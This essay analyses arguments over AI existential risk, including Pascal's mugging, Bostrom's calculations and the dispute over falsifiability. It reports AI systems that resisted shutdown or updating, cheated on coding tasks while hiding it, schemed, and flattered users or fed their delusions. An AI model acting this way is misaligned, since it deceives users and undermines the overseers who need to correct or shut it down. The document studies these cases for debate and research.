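Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you give him five dollars. The arrows are a notation for numbers too big to write in the ordinary way. Even 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

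An expected-value maximiser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The stranger is almost certainly lying, so the maximiser gives his threat a tiny probability. But one standard way of assigning probabilities only halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of information needed to describe it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 takes very little information to describe. The threat can therefore grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagined a probability written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still leaves roughly 3↑↑↑↑3, so the maximiser pays the stranger.

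Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay. He wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars. He worried that an AI built to calculate this way would have no such doubts, and he asked philosophers for a solution because he didn't have one.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow. Pascal sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will, so the offer is a bad one. When the mugger raises it to 2,000 times, Pascal lowers the probability because he doubts that the man has that much money. The mugger then claims magic powers that can provide any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy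 days. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one to Pascal. He admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal could have escaped by trusting the mugger less as the offer grew, as he did when the offer was in money. If he had thought a promise of a hundred times as many days was a hundred times less likely to come true, the mugger would have gained nothing by raising the offer. Pascal could also have denied that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, or refused to act on probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁶. Each of these responses has difficulties, so philosophers still argue about the case.

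Pascal's wager, his argument for believing in God, has an infinite payoff of eternal bliss, so any probability above zero gives an infinite expected value. Yudkowsky thought this was easy to answer, because another god might promise the same infinite reward for the opposite behaviour, and the two infinities would cancel. In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger assures Pascal that his powers are "strictly finite". Finite payoffs seldom cancel exactly, so the mugging is harder to dismiss. People arguing about AI often use the two names interchangeably.

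### The charge

The journalist Dylan Matthews brought the charge to a wide audience in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He had attended a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Several of them told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with the danger from AI. In a passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), he wrote that people commonly answered his doubts by saying that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk from AI trumped global poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future.

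Matthews replied that you could use this logic to defend just about anything. If a wizard says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 for a spell, then by the same multiplication you should pay him. Matthews was criticizing people who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction "to the exclusion of anything else", not everyone who worries about AI.

Evans (2015) had made the same charge more harshly earlier that year in *The Great AI Swindle*. He wrote that people who worry about unfriendly AI "tend to argue" that some brainpower should go into preventing disaster even if its probability is very low. Unlike Matthews, who was reporting conversations, Evans named nobody and described no occasion when anyone had said this. He added that the argument flattered those who made it and brought them a "lucrative income stream". He acknowledged that some of its most vocal proponents had been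 the first to identify the fallacy, but did not ask whether they had then avoided it.

People have since used the phrase more loosely. One contributor to a programmers' discussion site wrote that a "1% chance of humanity going extinct is exactly the pascals mugging doomerism". But 1 per cent is a hundred trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger, and most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* complained that people applied the name to any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes, and Yudkowsky eventually regretted coining it.

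In April 2026 people were still making the Pascal's mugging charge, and some applied it to themselves. One participant in an online discussion said he had mostly encountered it among people who worried that they were being mugged into working on AI safety. Another applied it to the AI industry. He asked readers to imagine that they run Microsoft and a stranger in an alley offers to create God and make them God's boss for $140 billion.

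### Bostrom's billionth of a billionth

The best written evidence for the charge is a passage in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He estimated that the future could hold at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length if civilisation spreads through space and most minds run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, he wrote, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

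Bostrom's arithmetic is wrong. A 1 per cent chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the two gives 10³⁰ lives, but his figure of a hundred billion times a billion is only 10²⁰. A reader asked about the discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed that Bostrom had understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The correct figure makes the passage more extreme, so the error doesn't help him against the charge.

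The reduction in the passage, 10⁻²⁰, is also 10,000 times smaller than the 10⁻¹⁶ probability that Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise. If Pascal was foolish to act on that probability, it is hard to see why anyone should act on a smaller one.

But Bostrom did not say that real efforts to reduce existential risk are so ineffective. His paper covers every kind of existential risk, and he uses the calculation to help convey how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. Just before it, he gives a milder version, in which at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future and cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10⁸ lives. From these two calculations, he writes that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. In a note to that paragraph, he warns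 of unresolved problems with "extremely small chances". He goes on to recommend maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, and calls this at best a rule of thumb.

He also reports that people who have studied the subject typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, so he was not asking anyone to worry about a disaster he considered wildly improbable. He argues that if even a reduction this small would be worth so much, a realistic one would be worth far more. A reader who distrusts multiplying by probabilities as small as 10⁻²⁰ has no reason to accept that premise. Such a reader can still agree that a reduction of one percentage point would be enormously valuable, which is all that most of the paper requires. Only the claim about the *tiniest* reduction depends on reasoning like the mugger's.

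Later retellings dropped the distinction. In 2015 a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom repeated the calculation and presented it as his reason for thinking that his work could matter more than anything else. A defender of AI safety work reported asking Bostrom about this, and Bostrom said he had never made the argument that way to the journalist. Someone else pointed out that the journalist could have taken it directly from the 2013 paper, and both may be right. A third participant had heard "Bostrom-style" arguments in person from many of the AI risk advocates he had spoken to.

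The replies to Matthews contain similar admissions. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), objected that MIRI had disowned this kind of reasoning years earlier. Someone who had been at the same conference as Matthews answered that he had never attributed it to MIRI, only to people he met at the conference, and that "people definitely used this reasoning". Carey accepted that the size of the stakes alone might persuade some attendees, and suggested that they stop using the argument if it annoyed even effective altruists.

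Alexander, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), wrote that the AI risk movement neither depended on the argument nor used it "very often", which concedes that it sometimes did. He then defended the multiplication. Matthews had said that nobody could tell whether a $1,000 donation to MIRI cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a number that Alexander counted as 10⁻⁶⁶. Alexander answered that nothing is ever that unlikely. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The researcher has also won the lottery twice in a row, and an election between Trump and Sanders has just ended in a tie. Alexander put the chance of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than 10⁻⁶⁶.

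This is a good reply to Matthews's figure, but he could have chosen a less absurd one. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, a donation that cut the risk by 10⁻³⁰ would save 10²⁰ lives in expectation, and most people would refuse to donate on that basis, just as they would refuse to pay the wizard. Alexander thought that people who take calculation seriously sometimes have to accept strange results. He gave less than a third of his donations to charities working on existential risk, and said he could not justify this except as a way of staying sane.

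Some proponents did argue like the mugger in conversation, and Bostrom published a calculation of the same form, so the claim that none ever did is false. Academic versions of the argument have since become more guarded. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes that reducing the probability "by even a tiny amount could plausibly score very highly" in expected value, but gives no figure for the reduction.

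### The reply that the chances are not small

Proponents more often deny that the argument needs tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky wrote the best-known version of this reply in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), after someone accused him of repeating Pascal's wager because he had mentioned an infinite future. He said the wager fails because its payoff has a tiny probability and equally tiny probabilities promise opposite payoffs for the same act, not because the payoff is large. He argued that people know a large payoff can make a tiny probability seem to matter, so when they hear of a large payoff they assume its probability is tiny. His examples were unconventional physics and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He did not mention AI, but the same reasoning easily applies to it. Proponents' estimates of p(doom) run from about 1 per cent to near certainty,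 and probabilities that high are worrying even without counting trillions of future people.

In *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, Yudkowsky typed the title three times in capitals in reply to a critic who believed that a recorded talk in support of MIRI had relied on odds of 1 in 2,000. Before watching the talk, he promised to disown it if it claimed no better odds than that of saving the world, because he did not take on long-term projects with so little chance of success. He found no such figure. The speaker had put the chance of advanced AI at 80 per cent, the chance that it would kill us without safeguards at 80 per cent, the chance that people would manage to build safeguards at 40 per cent, and the chance that current work would be the reason at 30 per cent. The product is nearly 8 per cent. Yudkowsky said that sane people start internet companies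 on such odds, though he didn't accept every number.

The critic then attacked the last figure, arguing that a donor could rely on it only if there were a 30 per cent chance that humanity would live if MIRI got its funding and die if it didn't. No donor, the critic said, could be so confident of having picked the one organisation that mattered. This objection had nothing to do with how dangerous AI was, and it was much better than the accusation about 1 in 2,000.

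### God's coin

The critic's objection reappeared in April 2026 as a general argument that both sides had been discussing the wrong number, p(doom). On this view, whether something is a Pascal's mugging depends on the difference-making probability, which is the probability that a given act or project changes whether the catastrophe happens.

Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make it land on heaven in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do this is one in a bajillion, but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. He says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent. He is right about the chance of hell, but you should still keep your wallet because giving it to him is so unlikely to change the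 outcome.

A proponent who answers the charge by citing a high p(doom) is in the same position as the stranger in Pascal's mugging, at least when talking to someone deciding whether to give money. Matthews asked the right question, which was what a $1,000 donation would achieve. Carey did not answer it when he replied that researchers gave even odds of human-level AI between 2035 and 2050.

A very high p(doom) can make the problem worse, since disaster may be likely because nobody can prevent it. In April 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chances had become very poor, a reader said that people had been right to reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging when it concerned the size of the risk. But if the chance of *averting* the catastrophe was as small as Yudkowsky now suggested, the reader thought the comparison was "entirely appropriate". The reader would have withdrawn the objection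 if the chance of success was still over 1 per cent.

The 2026 argument has an important limit. In the discussion, one participant said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what a country should do, and take for granted that governments could reduce the risk substantially if they tried. The argument's author agreed that this assumption was safe enough to leave unstated, but considered the corresponding assumption about a single person, that you can probably avert doom if doom is likely, "way too doubtful" to leave out. So a high p(doom) is a reasonable answer to someone who says that governments are being mugged, but a poor one to someone choosing a career.

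Another participant called the exercise a straw man, because everyone he knew who declined to donate to AI safety gave the small chance of helping as their reason. That may be true of the people he knows, but the contributor who objected to a 1 per cent chance of extinction was plainly talking about the size of the risk.

The author thought that individuals do have a good enough chance of making a difference, because any of us is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, since billions of people are about as close to a president and very few of them have changed a president's mind. Work meant to prevent a catastrophe may also help to cause one. People in AI safety often accuse one another of this, and the author accepted that anyone entering the field should consider both the chance of preventing a catastrophe and the chance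 of causing one. If the two chances were equal, they would cancel out, much like the rival gods in Pascal's wager.

### Many small contributions

A more convincing defence is that nobody works on AI risk alone. One reply to the 2026 argument changed the example to involve a bajillion separate acts, each costing a wallet and contributing a bajillionth of what is needed to make the coin land heads. A rule against acting on tiny probabilities forbids each of these acts, so the wallets are saved and everyone ends up in hell. If the acts together are clearly worthwhile, it seems wrong to reject each one because its contribution is small.

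Small contributions add up only when they have a real joint effect, so their adding up elsewhere does not justify paying the stranger in the original thought experiment. If he is lying, many wallets achieve no more than one. Yudkowsky made a similar distinction when he wrote that each extra dollar in any large effort raises the probability of success only slightly. He would call the effort a Pascal's wager only if the whole of it had a tiny chance of success and someone used the size of the payoff to dismiss the question of whether to spend the money elsewhere. He could therefore support work on AI while also holding, in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, that people who build their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous reward will almost certainly fail.

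Elections work the same way. Carey quotes Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the 2015 conference, who put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People may doubt that the candidates differ enough to justify the effort, but Wiblin had never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff.

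In 2015, somebody applied the same reasoning to AI with invented but modest figures. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within a century and a 30 per cent chance that people can solve the safety problem by working on it harder and earlier. If a team of five raises the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30 per cent over their careers, the team has a 0.03 per cent chance of making the difference. Each member's share is 0.006 per cent, or about 1 in 17,000. The same person said it would be completely reasonable to think these figures far too optimistic, but then the argument should be about the figures.

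Suppose that 10,000 people together cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each person cuts the risk by 0.01 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, though a few people may do most of the good and the last to join may add almost nothing. The average is still ten billion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

| Act or event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One member of the five-person team makes the difference | about 1 in 17,000 |
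| Someone who crosses a British road once without looking is seriously injured | about 1 in 125,000 |
| One volunteer swings a US presidential election | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| One of the 10,000 people makes the difference, on average | 1 in a million |
| An asteroid big enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth in a given century | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
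| The reduction in risk in Bostrom's 2013 sum | 1 in 100 quintillion |

The rows about roads and asteroids give the chance that something bad happens, not the chance that a precaution prevents it, which must be smaller. People take the precautions anyway. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash caused by engine failure. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before take-off, although most will never face one. Nobody calls this a Pascal's mugging, so by that standard a one-in-a-million chance is not too small to act on.

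The worked sum also doesn't depend on counting future people. If extinction would kill the eight billion people alive now, a one in a million chance of preventing it is worth 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a good result for a career. Smaller effects or higher costs can change this. One critic considered spending $10 billion to reduce the chance of ten billion deaths by one in 10,000. That saves a million lives in expectation at $10,000 each, which the critic judged worse value than buying mosquito nets. At that price, a proponent would have to count future generations to show better value, and the argument would again depend on how much those generations matter.

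### How small is too small?

Philosophers disagree about whether one may ignore a probability just because it is tiny. Bradley Monton argues that a rational person can treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This deals with the mugger, but the result depends on how one divides up the risk. As EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out, a danger of 1 in 100 per century is only about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Anyone who ignored probabilities below one in a billion could therefore ignore the danger every minute for a hundred years. Petra Kosonen, who has studied several versions of Monton's rule, argues that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't defeat the argument for prioritizing the far future.

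Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view, that a chance of a large enough payoff is better than a modest certain good, however small the chance. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that both views have problems. A theory on which tiny chances of vast gains never outweigh modest certain goods implies that we should sometimes pass up an enormous gain to avoid a minute increase in risk, unless it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub demands a pint of beer by appealing to realistic, though infinitesimal, chances that everyday acts will affect humanity's future. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ has to explain why they would refuse this mugger's demand.

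Most of the case for AI existential risk doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because most proponents claim to be part of an effort with a fair chance of changing the outcome. But they have difficulty showing that the chance is real. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of asteroid strikes from observation, and airlines have records of engine failures, but nobody has measured how much 10,000 people reduce the risk from AI. The one percentage point in the worked sum is an assumption. Matthews complained that such probabilities were "literally just made up", which is a stronger objection than his wizard example. If the true effect were ten thousand times smaller, each person's share would be one in ten billion. At that level, even one of the defenders who cites pilots and asteroids thinks the comparison with Pascal's mugging becomes reasonable.

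## Is the case too vague to be tested?

Dylan Matthews complained in 2015 that proponents had made up their estimates of how much a donation could reduce the risk from AI. Barnett and colleagues make a broader complaint. They argue that nothing we might see AI do before the catastrophe would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, and that its methods are closer to theology than to science. By contrast, they consider belief in a flat Earth false but not theological, because it at least starts from something people observe.

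Critics who call the case untestable may mean any of three things. The first is that proponents' claims are too loose to restate, so nobody can say what would count for or against them. A proponent can answer that by writing the argument out in steps, as Carlsmith and Dung did. The second is that the claims are clear but rule out nothing that could happen before the catastrophe. To answer that, a proponent has to name an observation that would change their mind. The third is that the claims are testable but have no evidence in their favour, in which case a proponent has to produce some.

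Barnett and colleagues make all three complaints. They call the book an extended metaphor, its theory "functionally unfalsifiable", and its evidence a better argument for the opposite conclusion. These don't fit together easily, because if the evidence points against the theory, the theory must have predicted something. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the theory makes predictions on any natural reading, that the predictions failed, and that Yudkowsky and Soares then refused to be held to them. That would be a charge of moving the goalposts, and only the history of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments can settle it.

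A lack of evidence is also not always a reason to disbelieve a claim. Max Harms of MIRI gave the example of someone who claims, before the invention of the telescope, that the planets are worlds like ours and that many have moons. Nobody could have proved this, but nobody could have expected to see the moons either, so the lack of sightings was not evidence against the claim. Harms thinks a doubter should say instead that the idea seemed unlikely from the start. One reader replied that a person who guessed right without evidence was merely lucky, which is true but doesn't make the lack of sightings evidence against the claim. Harms accepts that missing evidence does count against a theory that predicts it, such as a theory that every AI the size of Anthropic's model Claude would be obviously sociopathic.

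### One theory or two?

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some observation in advance. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. On his view, calling a theory unfalsifiable means that it makes the same predictions as some rival, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. If a critic says "MIRI's theory is unfalsifiable, therefore it is false", the same argument could be used against the critic's own view.

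Another participant disagreed, and compared the claim that Jesus will come again with the claim that he won't. The second claim would be refuted if he came tomorrow, but the first wouldn't be refuted if he didn't, because it gives no date. So one theory can be falsifiable when its rival is not. This is the usual meaning of "falsifiable", and the one Barnett had in mind when he used the word about MIRI.

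Kokotajlo answered that each day without a second coming is slight evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the believer sets a deadline. Suppose you give even odds to two theories: that Jesus will return on some day in the next hundred years, with every day equally likely, and that he never will. After fifty years without a return, the probability of the first theory has fallen from a half to a third. Without a deadline, the probability might hardly have changed. Waiting would similarly do little to lower the probability of a theory that AI will kill everyone at some unspecified time after it becomes powerful enough.

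Kokotajlo was wrong about the ordinary meaning of "unfalsifiable" but right about what follows from it. If MIRI's theory and its rivals make the same predictions until it is too late, that is unfortunate for anyone who has to decide what to do, but it is not evidence for the rivals. He thought the concept was more useful for judging people, because fortune-tellers avoid predictions that could embarrass them, while good forecasters look for ways to bet against the people around them. By this standard he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who write about AI risk, and he thought that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, although Kokotajlo considers them a less extreme version of MIRI's. So Barnett was objecting to how MIRI argues, not to every forecast of disaster.

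Kokotajlo also argued that proponents had made risky predictions, at least compared with most people. They expected general AI that acted as an agent, when many others thought AI would remain a set of tools or not arrive in their lifetimes. He compared them to someone in a burning room who says that the fire will spread, that the room will get hotter and that the dog will die. Anyone who expected the fire to go out has already been proved wrong. But the first two forecasts can't settle a dispute with somebody who also expected the fire to spread but thinks the dog will escape. A critic added that other futurists, such as Ray Kurzweil, had predicted powerful AI without MIRI's pessimism, so the arrival of powerful AI doesn't especially support MIRI's account of the danger.

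### Cookies and plots

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training AIs with methods like today's will give them preferences that nobody intended or could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues reply that developers have already built many AIs with these methods, so the theory should have implications for them. They want the theory to have some support from existing systems, though they agree that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence would be unreasonable. In the chapter that argues for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, Barnett and colleagues found an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models.

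Next, they point out that millions of people use AIs in situations that never came up in training, and give them new tools and powers. "Yet we rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone," they write, although they think the theory would most naturally predict that we would.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already explained why they learn little from this. In the book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they point out that a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one. Developers train a chatbot repeatedly until it says it is friendly, so they consider that statement weak evidence about what drives it.

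Barnett and colleagues object that one could explain away anyone's good behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, and perhaps most of the possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous. They argue that nobody should take the poisoning theory seriously without specific evidence, and they say the same of the possibility that AIs are "secretly harboring malicious motives".

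The example answers the claim that today's AIs are secretly plotting murder, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't make. They contrast an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose stranger drives happen to line up with helpfulness under normal conditions. A closer comparison would be a new employee on probation who brings cookies every day. You have no reason to suspect poison, but you can't tell whether the baking will continue once the job is permanent. Barnett and colleagues are right that someone needs a reason to expect the worse answer, but by describing the alternative as malice, they make it sound much less plausible than the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

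### Human or alien?

Since both kinds of AI would behave well in ordinary use, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies recommends looking at unusual cases, and gives six:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic said that the final version behaved roughly like other models.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid being updated.
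- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks. One user said that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where this was harder to spot.
- Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions, sometimes with terrible results.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases are exactly what a theory of "alien drives" predicts, and that they count against the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of the behaviours are "distinctly human, not alien", since Hitler was human and people also flatter, cheat and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare, and conclude that the cases instead support a theory of human drives.

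The two sides use "alien" differently. Barnett and colleagues mean unlike anything people do. Yudkowsky and Soares also use it for drives "toward ends that nobody intended", which would cover the xAI chatbot that praised Hitler, since xAI did not intend that. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare their theory with a different rival, the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. The six cases do count against that rival, but they do little to show whether the drives behind the behaviour are human or alien, because either would explain it. It is not much comfort if the drives are human. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on LessWrong, pointed out that people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide.

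The supplement has better evidence for strangeness elsewhere. Two language models left to talk to each other drift into bizarre gibberish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing the game Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K. added the fascination with spirals that several models have shown. But Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs plausibly have many human-like concepts from the start, because developers first train them on a vast amount of human writing. An AI with human concepts can still have strange motives, but a completely alien mind seems less likely if Carlsmith is right.

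Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the odd things models do when people "jailbreak" them by crafting inputs to get around their rules. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to make it misbehave. This is a fair objection to the jailbreak evidence, but it doesn't apply to the Grok episode. As S.K. pointed out, the prompt blamed for that episode came from xAI and only told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them.

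One reader of the essay doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares would have changed their minds if none of the six cases had happened. The supplement lends this doubt some support by warning that lessons from language models may not carry over to a superintelligence at all. If that is right, Barnett and colleagues' reinterpretation of the six cases does little to weaken the theory, but the cases also do little to support it.

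The theory then depends more on the comparison with evolution and contraceptives that MIRI had already used in its technical agenda. Barnett and colleagues think we can learn little from this about gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small changes that reduce its errors. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain stores and nothing that a person learns during life, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think gradient descent is more like a child's upbringing, and say that someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will reliably condemn it too.

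Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, one person replied that developers choose only a fairly simple rule for scoring and updating the network, short enough to fit into DNA, and see what works. They don't choose the individual changes. S.K. added that many cultures teach people that sex outside marriage is wrong, with mixed results. Developers can change every connection without knowing which changes would produce a particular motive, so gradient descent gives them less control than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Their distinction still weakens the analogy with evolution, because developers can correct behaviour directly and evolution cannot.

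### Predicting the end without the path

In 2024 Barnett had made a related argument about confidence. MIRI had just published an account of its communications strategy, and several people there seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent if the world did not pause AI development. Barnett put it below 20 per cent. He wrote that anyone whose model of reality justified such confidence should be able to make "novel predictions" from that model about the time before doom, so that others could check it. He knew of no major prediction by MIRI in twenty years that had been confirmed in this way.

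People can think AI *might* go badly without special knowledge, but to be nearly sure, they must know something that most experts don't. Such knowledge normally affects their other forecasts too.

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky's answer is that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. Barnett called this a cop-out, but other people gave good examples of predictable endpoints. Scientists can say something about the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months from now. Nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a quintillion. You can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat you without being able to predict its moves. Leonardo da Vinci guessed from watching birds that people would be able to fly, long before anybody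 knew what an aeroplane would look like.

One critic agreed that knowing how a process ends doesn't tell you everything about the middle, but argued that it should usually tell you something that a person with a different theory wouldn't expect. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say beforehand where it will appear in the sky, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had a figure for two months, and forecasts of the climate in 2100 come with forecasts for 2040 and 2070.

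Several examples given in Yudkowsky's defence also fit this rule. The law that gives the atom's chance of surviving an hour also gives its chance of surviving one minute (a half) and two minutes (a quarter), and physicists can check both with a large sample. We trust Stockfish because chess programs have already beaten people in many games. Barnett thought the chess comparison also assumed most of what it was meant to show. It treats humanity and AI as two players in a game that only one can win, assumes that the AI wants to win, and leaves open whether winning means killing everyone or just getting more resources.

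Leonardo is a better example for proponents, since he had no flying machines to test. But birds showed him only that flight was possible. Barnett objected to the figure of 80 per cent, which needs much more support than that. He did not deny that superintelligence was possible or could be dangerous.

One worried participant predicted that developers would build a fairly safe AI that could do many office jobs before anyone built a deadly one, and asked whether people would take their concerns more seriously if this happened. It is hard to see why anyone should, because a prediction supports one side only if the other side expected something different, and optimists also expect safe and useful office AIs.

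Another critic noted that people at MIRI had become more pessimistic over the years, and argued that if evidence had changed their minds, it could have turned out differently, so their theory must have been testable all along. Others replied that people can also learn by thinking, as a mathematician does when she proves a theorem. One said they had grown more pessimistic partly by watching other people propose visibly flawed solutions and fail to learn from them, and predicted that researchers would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. This prediction has the merit that it could turn out to be false. But it would come true even if developers could make AI safe without a clear theory, which Barnett and colleagues think developers have been doing.

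### How much should good behaviour count?

Proponents can also argue that weak AIs would behave well whether or not powerful ones would. S.K. pointed out that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying. Good behaviour today would then fit both the theory that powerful AIs will behave well and the theory that they won't. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how strongly each theory predicted it.

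Suppose you start with even odds between two theories. On the risk theory, training gives AIs goals that will become disastrous once the AIs are powerful. On the rival theory, developers will find and fix faults in time. The risk theory says there is a 90 per cent chance that weak models will behave well, and the rival says 99 per cent. You then see them behave well. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the risk theory is

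0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

Seeing an AI behave well lowers the probability of the risk theory only from 50 per cent to about 48 if the theory had made good behaviour almost as likely as the alternative did. If the theory had given good behaviour a 20 per cent chance, the same calculation would lower its probability to about 17 per cent. The observation is the same in both cases, so the argument is about how likely proponents had said good behaviour would be before they saw it.

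Their older writings support both numbers. Bostrom's 2014 passage about a machine that behaves perfectly in testing before it turns on people fits 90 per cent much better than 20. But an article on Arbital, MIRI's old reference site, said that once an AI realises it is a program on a computer that people can shut down, we should expect it by default to start wondering how to prevent this. A critic argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 plainly knew all this about itself, and asked whether anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. Someone replied that a model with such a good grasp of its situation would also know that the attempt would fail. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a model that does nothing could be harmless or could just expect an attempt to fail.

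The same critic complained that proponents count experiments as confirmation too quickly. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, and noted that Omohundro had predicted this in 2008. The researcher Neel Nanda said a colleague had read a model's written reasoning and found that it mostly seemed to be trying to finish its maths problems. When the two of them told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, it stopped resisting. Someone familiar with Palisade's work answered that models sometimes resisted even after many explicit instructions, and that making the problems harder had almost no effect. So the experiment did not clearly confirm Omohundro's prediction, but Nanda's explanation did not account for all the results either.

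Bayes' rule also helps with the common complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as evidence and good behaviour as meaningless. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI that acts nice 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they say a Claude model's resistance to being made harmful is not strong evidence that it cares about harmlessness, because many crude substitutes for caring would produce the same resistance.

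A proponent can consistently treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose good behaviour is 90 per cent likely under the risk theory and 99 per cent likely under its rival. Bad behaviour is then 10 per cent likely under the risk theory and 1 per cent likely under its rival, so seeing it once would raise the probability of the risk theory from 50 per cent to about 91. But good behaviour must still count as some evidence against the risk theory, and ten independent observations of it would lower that probability from 50 per cent to about 28. Real observations are far from independent, since a million polite conversations with one model provide little more evidence than the first few thousand. Still, a proponent who holds that good behaviour is no evidence has to say that both theories predicted it equally strongly, in which case bad behaviour is no evidence either.

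### The rival theory and the Ponzi scheme

Barnett and colleagues' own theory is that developers will make AI safe by releasing it, watching what goes wrong and fixing it, as engineers did with cars and planes. They point out that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by patching one problem after another, without having to discover a "solution to AI alignment".

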